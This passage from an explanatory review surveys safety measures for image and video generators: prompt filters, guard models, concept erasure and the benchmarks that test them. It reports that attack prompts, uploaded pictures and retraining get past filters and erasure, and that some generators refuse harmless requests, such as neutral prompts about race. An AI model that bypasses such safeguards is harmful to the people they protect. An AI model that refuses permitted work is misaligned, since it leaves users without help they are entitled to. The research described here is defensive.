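Jin and colleagues also compared twelve prompt filters, using 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful ones, and 2,000 that other researchers had written to evade filters. They labelled the prompts by hand and found that 36% of those in I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, were safe or irrelevant. Any test using the original labels would have scored a filter lower for correctly passing those prompts.

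| Prompt filter | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | Word blocklist | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | Trained classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Trained classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| Azure | Commercial service | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Commercial service | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google | Commercial service | 75.9% | 9.6% |
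| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | Language model | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 90.8% | 54.8% |

The word list missed five out of six harmful prompts. Among the other filters, higher recall mostly came with more false alarms. GPT-4o caught the most harmful prompts, but it flagged more than half of the prompts that real users had written for harmless pictures. Adding a few examples to its instructions cut that share to 29%, while recall fell only to 87%.

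OpenAI's moderation service ranked prompts better than any other filter in this table, scoring a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. Its low recall is therefore largely due to a high threshold, which a customer could lower.

A high threshold makes sense when harmful requests are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then among a million prompts GPT-4o-mini would catch about 840 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 137,000. OpenAI's service would catch about 440 and wrongly flag about 1,400. A company that blocks every flagged request might prefer OpenAI's service, while one that sends flagged requests to a slower check could use GPT-4o-mini.

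The filters also differed in the kinds of prompts they caught. OpenAI's service caught 70% of the sexual prompts but only 5% of those that infringed copyright, compared with 93% and 88% for GPT-4o. Some of that gap probably reflects the tools' different purposes, since a general moderation service may have no rule against drawing a cartoon character.

Jin and colleagues added a prompt filter and an image filter to open-weight generators and tried five published attack methods. The share of attempts that produced a picture human reviewers confirmed as harmful ranged from 0% to about 8%. Two of the methods got roughly half their attempts past both filters, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. Studies that count every bypass as a success will therefore exaggerate the danger. The benchmark's software can also test video generators, though the main results are for pictures.

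### Harmless requests that get refused

Ordinary prompts are a weak test of over-refusal because few of them come close to breaking a rule. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories that sound dangerous, such as a request for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. A language model wrote the prompts and removed any that were harmful, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They then kept the prompts that a different model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

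The researchers tested image generators on 1,800 of these and 1,785 harmful counterparts. They used a majority vote of three AI models to judge the pictures. In the table, a "safe result" for a harmful prompt is a refusal or a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
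| DALL·E 3, through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.898) between safety and over-refusal, and concluded that the two involve a basic trade-off. The table only partly supports this conclusion. Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT are at opposite extremes, which is consistent with a trade-off. But DALL·E 3 through the API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX and also gave safe results more often, so a better filter can increase safety while reducing over-refusal.

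Some refusals followed no sensible pattern. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. It rejected a video-game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes but accepted a realistic scene of criminals planning them.

The Stable Diffusion checker also did badly on sexual content, which its developers designed it to detect. It blocked the picture for 16.5% of the harmful sexual prompts and let a harmful picture through for 60.3%. Even if every blocked picture was harmful, its recall was only about 21%, much worse than its F1 score in UnsafeBench suggests. The two tests used different pictures, and the AI judges in OVERT also saw the prompts, which may have made them stricter.

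DALL·E 3 refused harmless prompts almost three times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspected that OpenAI applied stricter policies to the general public, but they couldn't inspect either system to check. An outside test of a closed product measures the combined effect of all its safety mechanisms on the day of the test, rather than the effect of any one filter.

These rates also don't predict how often an ordinary user will get a refusal, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause one. In *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, generators refused only 5 of 7,200 prompts. FLUX Pro made all five refusals, and human experts judged those prompts harmless.

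Image generators can refuse prompts about everyday subjects if a company treats the topic itself as risky. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of requests. The prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused on all three attempts included neutral ones about the social outlook of Persian people and the treatment of women in Bangladesh. Such refusals also distort research on bias, because the researchers could score Nano Banana 2 only on the pictures it produced.

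### Do guard models follow the policy?

A guard model is useful mainly because it can apply whatever policy the operator gives it. A hospital's training site may need pictures of nude patients that a children's app must block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards change their verdicts when the policy changes.

One test combined 265 pictures with 28 policies to make 2,000 cases. Nearly every picture was acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. Three AI models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting. Fixed rules then turned the majority's answers into the verdicts treated as correct. People who judged samples of the cases without seeing these verdicts agreed with 89% of them.

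The main measure, the policy shift score, uses pairs of cases with the same picture but different correct verdicts. A guard gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly, so one that ignored the policy and always gave the same verdict on a picture would score zero.

| Guard | Accuracy | Policy shift score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.4% | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| SafeGuard-VL 7B | 53.4% | 4.0 | 0.15 s |
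| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 50.8% | 4.5 | 0.13 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1% | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

About half of the cases were violations, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The first three guards in the table did barely better than that, and their shift scores show that they almost never adjusted to the policy. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google did much better but still got at least one verdict wrong in about half of the pairs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

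SafeGuard-VL scored 4.0 even though it was designed to follow changing policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which introduced the guard, reported that it beat earlier methods on the paper's own benchmark. In *SingGuard* (2026), which tested guards on conversations that include pictures, SafeGuard-VL's F1 was 0.93 on one set of jailbreak attempts but 0.47 when judging an assistant's responses in a different dataset. *SingGuard* warns that guards trained on jailbreak templates can do very well on benchmarks that use similar templates. A high score on one benchmark may therefore mostly reflect its similarity to the training data.

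The same caution applies to PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues built themselves. Half of their test used policies from the same family as its training data. Its accuracy fell to 70% on the other half, which used new policies, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 78%. PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher shift score on that half, 70 against 56. It may suit a company that needs fast answers under familiar rules better than one whose rules change often.

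Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects. It raised the shift score of an open Qwen model from 19 to 30, but it also raised the time per picture from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Song and colleagues also trained versions of their own guard to reason first, and these did worse than the versions that answered at once. A larger model with different training could benefit more, so these results don't settle whether OpenAI is right to use a reasoning monitor. The tests used mainly English policies and only still pictures.

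### Two readings of one prompt

A prompt filter has to predict what a separate program, the generator, will draw. The generator produces a picture G(p, z) from a prompt p and random noise z, but the filter receives only p, which it usually processes with its own smaller text encoder. The filter can misjudge a prompt if its encoder represents the words differently from the generator's encoder. Even a filter that represented the words perfectly would face some uncertainty, because the same prompt can produce a harmless picture with one z and a prohibited picture with another.

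In *InGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba gave the same pornographic prompts to five open-weight models and had another AI model label the pictures. HunyuanImage 2.1 produced pornographic pictures for 77% of the prompts and FLUX.2 klein for 31%. Because generators can differ this much, a prompt filter that suits one of these two would be too strict or too lax for the other.

Dialect provides a cleaner test because it changes the wording but not the requested picture. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. One trained classifier flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more of the harmful prompts in Jamaican English, catching 25% compared with 30% in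 standard English. Random typing errors that changed the prompts by a similar amount didn't have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to the dialects in particular.

Dialect had little effect on the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the same request produced similar images in each dialect even though the filter classified it differently. Training the classifier on equal amounts of each dialect removed most of the gap. A language model produced the translations, so the effect on real speakers could be larger or smaller.

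The gap between words and pictures can exist even within one model. In an experiment described in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for prohibited content. The models usually refused when the prompt used the ordinary word. When it used an unfamiliar name that they had also learned, only one model ever refused, although the models could still draw feet. A developer who didn't know the unfamiliar name would have no reason to test it.

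InGuard, developed by Alibaba researchers, tries to close the gap by moving the checks inside the generator. The first check uses embeddings from the generator's own text encoder to block unsafe prompts, adjust the embeddings of risky ones towards a safe picture, and leave harmless ones alone. The second estimates the finished picture partway through denoising and stops the process if the estimate looks prohibited. This saved at least half of the denoising steps on the requests it stopped.

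With InGuard, 97.9% to 98.8% of results across the five generators were safe, which matched or beat conventional filters. InGuard also interfered with harmless requests 58% to 74% less than those filters did. These are the developers' results on their own benchmark, whose prompts describe ordinary web pictures and don't try to evade filters. The results suggest that sharing the generator's encoder helps with normal traffic, but they don't show that it would stop a determined attacker.

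The best-known failure of filters in a commercial product came in January 2024, when sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread from 4chan to X. One post had more than 47 million views before it was removed. Members of a Telegram group had discussed ways around the filters in Microsoft's Designer and Bing Image Creator, and Microsoft changed Designer after the images spread. The episode showed that filters could fail against people who kept trying and shared their methods, but it does not measure the filters' recall.

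### Video and sound

The simplest way to filter a video is to run an image classifier on some of its frames. Sampling saves money but can miss brief content. A filter that checks one frame per second has a one-in-five chance of catching something that is visible for a fifth of a second. Checking more frames makes false alarms more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, checking 20 frames per video will flag 18% of harmless videos. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to be classified the same way.

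Checking more frames doesn't help when every frame is harmless by itself. A hand near a face could be part of a caress or a slap, and only the movement shows which. Sound can change the meaning too. Footage of a peaceful crowd becomes incitement if the voice-over tells viewers to attack the people in it.

In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested generators that accept text, pictures, sound and video together and produce video with sound. They wrote 11,024 harmful requests using every combination of two or more kinds of input. In 1,450 of them, the inputs were harmful only in combination.

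When three AI models judged the videos, all three agreed on only 62% of them, and they missed some harm that came from picture and sound together. Jiang and colleagues therefore had three experts review all 32,592 videos, and all three experts agreed on 96%. These results are a reason for caution about any video benchmark that relies on AI judges alone.

By the experts' count, the attack success rate was between 73% and 92% for the three open generators and 34% for Seedance 2.0, a closed service with commercial safeguards. Seedance's rate ranged from 6% to 66% depending on which kinds of input the testers combined, so a test with text prompts alone could be very misleading about its safety. The study can't show how much of Seedance's advantage came from filters and how much from the model's training.

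The researchers also ran eight guards on the requests. SafeWatch, which checks only video, caught 10%. The two guards that could process every kind of input caught 61% and 72%. The better one, GuardReasoner-Omni, caught 86% of the openly harmful requests but only about half of those whose purpose was disguised. Among requests with four inputs, it caught 88% of those in which all four were openly harmful and 56% of those in which only one was.

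Jiang and colleagues trained a guard, PerceptGuard, to judge each input separately and then the whole request. Its training penalises it for rating a harmful combination of harmless inputs as no riskier than the inputs themselves. PerceptGuard caught 86% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 9% of 550 harmless ones, while GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 24%. PerceptGuard had better recall and fewer false alarms, but it had the advantage of training on the kinds of risk that its developers' benchmark measures.

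## Experiments on changing the model: concept erasure and safety fine-tuning

Filters don't change the generator, so anyone who bypasses them or runs the model without them can still use it to produce everything it learned to draw. Concept erasure acts on the generator itself. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods since 2022, and they still test many of them on an old open-weight model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xie and colleagues explain that erasure suppresses a concept without removing the influence of the training images the model learned it from. Erasure therefore takes much less computation than retraining, but knowledge of the concept may remain in the weights.

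### Steering during generation

Most of these methods build on classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + ω · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the unfinished picture, c is the user's prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, and ε(z, c) is the network's estimate of the noise in z given c. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the picture. The guidance scale, ω, sets how large that shift is, and 7.5 is a common value. The program uses the result, ε̂, to take the next step.

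A real estimate contains thousands of numbers, but an invented example can use two. Suppose that the first number tracks how strongly the picture shows a person and the second tracks nudity. The estimate is (1, 1) with an empty prompt and (2, 1.5) with the prompt "a woman on a beach", so the prompt's direction is (1, 0.5). With ω = 2, guidance gives:

(1, 1) + 2 · (1, 0.5) = (3, 2)

The prompt doesn't mention nudity, but the model associates beaches with bare skin, and guidance doubles that association.

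*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced a way to steer against it. The operator writes a description of unsafe content, h, and the network makes a third estimate using that description. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the correction as:

ε̂_safe = ε̂ − γ ⊙ [ε(z, h) − ε(z, ∅)]

The new term in brackets is the direction of the unsafe concept. γ is a list of weights, one for each number in the estimate, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The weights are zero wherever the picture isn't moving towards the unsafe concept, so most harmless pictures should change little.

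If the estimate for "nudity" is (1.2, 2), its direction is (0.2, 1). With both weights set to 1, the correction gives:

(3, 2) − (0.2, 1) = (2.8, 1)

The nudity number returns to the value it has with an empty prompt. The person number also falls slightly, because the two concepts overlap in this example. Concepts in real models also overlap, so steering can damage parts of a picture that nobody wanted to change.

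Many image programs offer a simpler tool, the negative prompt, which puts h in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula. Rearranging that formula gives the Safe Latent Diffusion correction with γ = ω − 1 everywhere and at every step. In the example, the result is again (2.8, 1). The main difference is that a negative prompt always pushes the picture away from h, while Safe Latent Diffusion can leave a harmless picture unchanged.

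### Writing the change into the weights

Steering works only while the program applies it. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses the same arithmetic to train the model, so that the change stays in the weights. *CRCE* (2025) describes the procedure, which uses two copies of the generator. One copy stays frozen and the other, the student, learns. At each training step, both receive the same noisy picture, x_t. The frozen copy estimates the noise with the concept's name, h, and with an empty prompt, and these two estimates set the student's target:

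ε_target = ε*(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε*(x_t, h) − ε*(x_t, ∅)]

Loss = ‖ε_θ(x_t, h) − ε_target‖²

ε* is an estimate by the frozen copy, ε_θ is an estimate by the student, whose weights are θ, and η sets how hard to push away from the concept. The loss is the squared distance between the student's estimate and the target.

In the example, the frozen copy's estimates are (1.2, 2) for "nudity" and (1, 1) for the empty prompt. With η = 1, the target is (1, 1) − (0.2, 1) = (0.8, 0). The student starts as an exact copy, so its first loss is 0.4² + 2² = 4.16. After successful training, its estimate for "nudity" is (0.8, 0). Guidance with ω = 2 turns this into (0.6, −1), so asking for nudity now pushes the picture away from it. The developer needs only the concept's name, not pictures of it. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network.

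Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces this gradual training with a single calculation. Inside cross-attention, a matrix of weights, W, converts the embedding of each word into a signal for the picture. UCE looks for a new matrix that sends each unwanted concept to the signal of a harmless replacement and leaves a list of other concepts alone. It minimises:

Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

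E is the list of concepts to erase, c_i is the embedding of one of them, and c_i* is the embedding of its replacement. P is the list of concepts to preserve, with embeddings c_j, and W_old is the original matrix. Both sums contain only squared errors of a linear calculation, so the best matrix has an exact formula:

W = [Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ] · [Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ]⁻¹

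The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a square table, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse.

Suppose embeddings also have two numbers, with "person" at (1, 0) and "nude" at (0, 1), and the original matrix leaves every embedding unchanged. The developer wants to map "nude" to "person" and keep "person" the same. The formula gives a matrix with the top row (1, 1) and the bottom row (0, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the embedding for "nude", (0, 1), gives (1, 0), so the model now treats "nude" as "person".

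However, "classical statue", at (0.5, 0.5), also becomes (1, 0), even though the developer never asked to change it. If the developer adds the statue to the preserve list, "nude" becomes (0.83, 0.17). The statue moves less, but some nudity returns. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but a language also has far more than three concepts.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports this trade-off in tests on everyday objects. UCE erased objects most thoroughly but was the worst at preserving others. ESD preserved other objects well but sometimes still drew the erased ones, such as a church.

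### Rewards and preferences

ESD and UCE need a word for the concept, but a picture can be sexual for reasons that no single word captures. In preference training, developers instead collect pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and train the model to make the safe picture more likely relative to the harmful one.

SafetyDPO applies this idea. *When Safety Collides*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, tested the method independently. SafetyDPO reduced the share of harmful pictures from 60% to 25% on prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark originally built for video, and from 27% to 5.5% on prompts from CoProV2. SafetyDPO's creators also made CoProV2, so the T2VSafetyBench result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar requests.

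Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, receives a score for each one, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The training prompts are a few blunt words such as "nudity". The total reward has a safety part and an alignment part:

r = λ₁ · r_safe + λ₂ · r_align

r_safe = s − 2u

A classifier gives each picture two scores, s for "neutral" and u for "porn", and the picture's reward is s − 2u. A picture with s = 0.7 and u = 0.2 gets 0.3, while one with s = 0.1 and u = 0.8 gets −1.5. Doubling the penalty on u raised the share of pictures without detected nudity from 83% to 98% on prompts with sexual themes.

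The alignment reward discourages the model from drawing just anything harmless, such as an empty room, which could succeed if safety were the only reward. A captioning model describes each picture, a word filter deletes sexual terms from the caption, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the remaining text. CLIP also compares the picture with a fixed description of a clothed person. Han and Li rescaled both rewards to a range of 0 to 1 and weighted them equally (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1). They also added a small trainable layer that changes how cross-attention handles the last four tokens of a prompt.

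Training took 12 hours of GPU time. The edited model generated one image for each of 4,703 test prompts, and a nudity detector found 38 exposed body parts in them, compared with 810 in the original model's images. The detector was a different program from the classifier that supplied the reward, so the drop wasn't just a result of the model learning to score well on that classifier.

### Editing the text encoder

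Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, changed only the generator's text encoder. A language model wrote 250 pairs of prompts that differed in the unwanted concept, such as a topless woman in a garden and a woman in a summer dress in a garden. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the embeddings which prompt in a pair contained the concept, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. Another loss kept the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

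If the embeddings are indistinguishable, the generator can't respond to them differently. Farashah and colleagues express this as a bound:

R_unsafe ≤ R_safe + ½d

R_unsafe is the probability that an unsafe prompt produces the concept, and R_safe is the same probability for a harmless prompt. The distance d runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of embedding. If R_safe is 1% and d is 0.1, unsafe prompts can produce the concept at most 6% of the time.

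The bound applies to prompts drawn from the same distribution as those used to calculate d. An attacker can choose other prompts, so the method still needs testing against attacks. Across three published sets of attack prompts, TEA reduced the average attack success rate from 92.6% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 42.8% to 7.5% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Training took five seconds. The edited encoders also lowered attack success on FLUX.1-dev, another open-weight model, without further training.

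### Newer generators and video

Many newer generators use flow matching. Instead of estimating noise, the network predicts a velocity, v, which gives the direction and speed at which the unfinished picture should change. The program then takes a step of length Δt:

next picture = current picture + v · Δt

A formula that refers only to noise estimates doesn't carry over directly. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, avoid the problem by comparing complete steps, which both kinds of generator take. The student's step under an unsafe prompt must match a frozen model's step under a safe one:

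step_student(x, unsafe prompt) ≈ step_frozen(x, safe prompt)

OPSD-Erase also addresses a mismatch in earlier training methods, many of which train the student on unfinished pictures from the original model. Once the student has changed, its own unfinished pictures differ from those it was trained on, and the difference can grow with each step. OPSD-Erase instead trains the current student on the unfinished pictures it generates itself. Zheng and colleagues report that this suppresses concepts more reliably than earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a flow-matching model.

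Video adds the problem of time. An unwanted object emerges gradually during denoising and occupies different places in different frames. An edit of fixed strength can therefore miss it or cause blur and jitter. *CleanVideo*, by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, adds small modules that change the video's internal representation only where needed. Each module contains a gate:

g = σ(visual score) · σ(time score) · σ(text score)

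The function σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. The visual score reflects whether the concept is appearing at that place, the time score reflects the stage of denoising, and the text score reflects the prompt. If the three converted scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the gate opens only to 0.08. A prompt about a beach therefore causes little change unless nudity is appearing in the video.

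Where the gate opens, the module moves the representation towards a replacement, such as "clothed" for "naked". In its developers' tests, the method outperformed four alternatives on three open video generators. Liao and colleagues limit it to visual concepts with a clear replacement or a clear way to delete them, which excludes harms such as political deception.

### What the tests count

Most of these studies use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that came with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Its creators collected them from the image gallery Lexica using 26 search terms for inappropriate content. Real users wrote the prompts, so they are more realistic than invented ones. But Jin and colleagues relabelled them and found that many aren't harmful. Most also don't produce the specific content that researchers are trying to erase in a particular study.

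Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three people label a Stable Diffusion 1.4 picture for each I2P prompt. Only 15.5% of the pictures showed nudity. A generator with no safeguards could therefore score about 84% in a test that counts pictures without nudity. A fairer measure compares the edited model with the original:

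Erasure proportion = (N_original − N_edited) / N_original

N_original and N_edited are the numbers of unwanted pictures that the original and edited models produced. A score of 100% means that the edited model produced none, and a negative score means that it produced more than the original.

NudeNet, the usual detector for sexual content, flags exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits. Those three made up 375 of the 810 detections for the original model in the ForceForget study, so a method can lower its total by covering feet. Han and Li counted a detection when NudeNet's score reached 0.6, while *When Safety Collides* used a threshold of 0.5, so their figures aren't directly comparable. NudeNet's classifications matched human labels for 82% of Chen and colleagues' pictures.

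Q16 covers a wider range of inappropriate pictures, including violence, but it labels them only as safe or unsafe and often misjudges hateful content. Han and Li trained a model to erase nudity and violence, but not hate. A version of Q16 then flagged 9.5% of the pictures the model generated from I2P's hate prompts, down from 32.5% before the training. Erasure may have spread to related harms, or the pictures may have become blander, and Q16's labels aren't enough to tell which.

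Kil and colleagues found a more basic fault in NudeNet and Q16, which often classify meaningless noise as safe. A generator that an edit has damaged so badly that it produces noise can therefore get an excellent safety score. The researchers instead had a vision-language model sort images into four groups: safe, partly harmful, fully harmful, and irrelevant to the prompt. Noise then counts as a failure to follow the prompt.

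### The NeurIPS 2025 comparison

Chen and colleagues' study, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the settings each method's creators recommended. It covered nudity, violence and horror. The researchers combined I2P with three smaller collections, for a total of 5,637 prompts. They used a visual question-answering model as the detector because it agreed with human labels better than NudeNet and the two other tools they tried.

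They also used an automated tool to produce 150 attack prompts for nudity, and generated ten pictures from each. The table shows the erasure proportion for seven of the methods. The last column shows FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. The FID scores are for versions of the methods that erased all three themes.

| Method | Nudity removed, I2P prompts | Nudity removed, attack prompts | FID on ordinary captions |
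|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 67.2% | 3.0% | 24.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 97.0% | 93.9% | 33.4 |
| ESD-x | 42.2% | 10.9% | 18.6 |
| ESD-u | 64.0% | 44.3% | 17.8 |
| SPM | 7.9% | 1.3% | 19.4 |
| UCE | 64.6% | 49.5% | 33.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.1% | 92.1% | 22.2 |

Results on ordinary prompts did not reliably predict results under attack. Medium steering removed slightly more nudity than ESD-u on I2P but almost none on the attack prompts. The removal rate for a negative prompt fell even further, from 83% to 6%. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting remained effective under attack but reduced picture quality.

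AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder against attack prompts, resisted attacks strongly and had moderate quality, but it took ten hours to train. SPM did little because it is designed to weaken its edit when a prompt's meaning is far from the erased word. This protects harmless prompts but also lets through prompts that lead to nudity indirectly.

The ranking changed when Chen and colleagues gave the methods 14 keywords covering nudity, violence and horror at once. Across the four prompt collections, maximum steering still removed 92% of the unwanted pictures, but UCE removed 26% and ESD-u 5%. The researchers attribute much of this to settings that must be adjusted for each concept. A poor result may therefore reflect the recommended settings more than the underlying method.

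Two tests of MACE, a method that edits cross-attention, gave very different results. In Chen and colleagues' test, its images matched ordinary captions far worse than those of any other method. Han and Li used the ready-made model from MACE's creators and found a much smaller loss. A developer using an erasure method would need to test the finished model, because a published score may not carry over to a different list of concepts.

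### Can users recover an erased concept?

Critics argue that erasure only hides a concept, and tests with attack prompts support this for many older methods. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against ESD and 43% against UCE. They succeeded 82% of the time against the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 93% against the unprotected model.

Newer methods do much better on these prompts, but a published set of attacks can't represent all attackers. GLoCE, which adds small modules for each erased concept, had an attack success rate of only 3% on the published sets. The rate rose to 38% when attackers could use the model's weights to search for prompts. TEA's rate in the same test was 4%. This second kind of test matters more for open-weight models because anyone can inspect their weights.

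Users can also get around erasure by uploading pictures. Han and Li gave 800 nude pictures to generators edited to erase nudity, and again asked for nudity. With five earlier methods, only 8% to 29% of the results contained no nudity, compared with 96% with ForceForget. The earlier methods mostly change how the model responds to words, but much of the nudity in this test came from the uploaded picture. The added harm may be limited, since the user already had a nude picture.

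Starting with a clothed picture is closer to how people make sexual deepfakes. In that test, two of the earlier methods, SafeGen and RECE, produced nudity about 40% of the time, and ForceForget never did. However, Han and Li used only one clothed picture, so the result is weak evidence about other people, poses or clothing.

Further training is harder to resist. Zheng and colleagues exclude it from the attacks that OPSD-Erase is meant to withstand, because someone who retrains a released model can in principle restore what its developer erased. Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to retraining an open question. Liao and colleagues claim resistance to recovery attacks only while the protected video system stays intact. Good results for these methods are therefore not evidence that their protections would survive the user-made fine-tunes that circulate for open-weight models.

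Supporters of erasure can reply that users of a hosted service can't retrain the model or remove a module. The relevant tests for such a service are attack prompts and uploads, and recent methods pass the published tests at high rates. Erasure could also make open-weight models harder to misuse, though the studies described here don't measure how many people the extra effort would deter.

### Damage to harmless pictures

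Erasing nudity can damage pictures of people in general. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks with how much it reduced exposed feet, armpits and bellies. Medium steering was the most selective, reducing the sexual body parts by 12 percentage points more than the harmless ones. SalUn, which trains on unsafe pictures, reduced the harmless parts by 6 points more than the sexual ones, apparently because it had associated the whole human body with nudity.

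Erasing a concept can also damage a model's pictures of unrelated subjects. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something irrelevant and disturbs the layout of other pictures. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once. A face recogniser then identified them less than 1% of the time, but its accuracy on 100 others also fell, from 90% to 83%.

Developers have two main ways to limit this damage, though neither eliminates it. They can train the model on harmless prompts as well, as TEA, OPSD-Erase and CleanVideo do, or confine the edit to part of the picture, as Kil and colleagues' method does. That method finds the regions where a specific kind of harm is appearing and steers each towards a matching safe alternative, such as a clothed body. TEA had the best picture quality of the five methods that kept average attack success below 5% on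 Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its pictures still matched their captions slightly less well than the original model's did.

The standard tests probably underestimate how much these methods degrade the model for some users. They use captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, so they would reveal little about damage to medical illustrations, breastfeeding advice or Renaissance paintings. Some measures of usefulness are also questionable. Han and Li count it as a success that ForceForget can still draw recognisable celebrities 91% of the time, but a company worried about deepfakes might prefer a lower figure.

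### When suppressing one harm strengthens another

Most early studies erased one concept at a time, but a real product has to prevent many kinds of harm. *When Safety Collides* tested steering against one category of harm on prompts from another. It applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones. It used NudeNet to check the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to check those from the violent prompts.

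| Category steered against | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering against hate increased sexual output from 67.2% to 72.4%. This can happen in the two-number example, where the sexual direction was (0.2, 1). If the hate direction were (0.3, −0.4), subtracting it from (3, 2) would give (2.7, 2.4), raising the nudity number from 2 to 2.4. Averaging the two directions gives (0.25, 0.3), and subtracting that average lowers the nudity number only to 1.7, compared with 1 when the steering targets nudity alone.

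The increase is modest, with 26 more harmful pictures out of 500, and it didn't appear in Stable Diffusion 3. Combining categories weakens protection much more, and more consistently. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sexual prompts produced harmful pictures 3.2% of the time when only the matching category was used and 48.8% when all seven were combined. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rates were 7.8% and 18.2%. SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding, also protected less when categories were combined.

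To solve this, the researchers choose one category at each denoising step, the one whose direction best matches the prompt's. On the T2VSafetyBench prompts, this reduced the share of harmful outputs from 25.2% with ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion to 9.8%, with little effect on picture quality. The method needs a separate noise estimate for each category, so adding categories takes more computing. Requests that combine two harms could also be harder to block, because the method steers against only one at a time.

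### Removing harmful pictures before training

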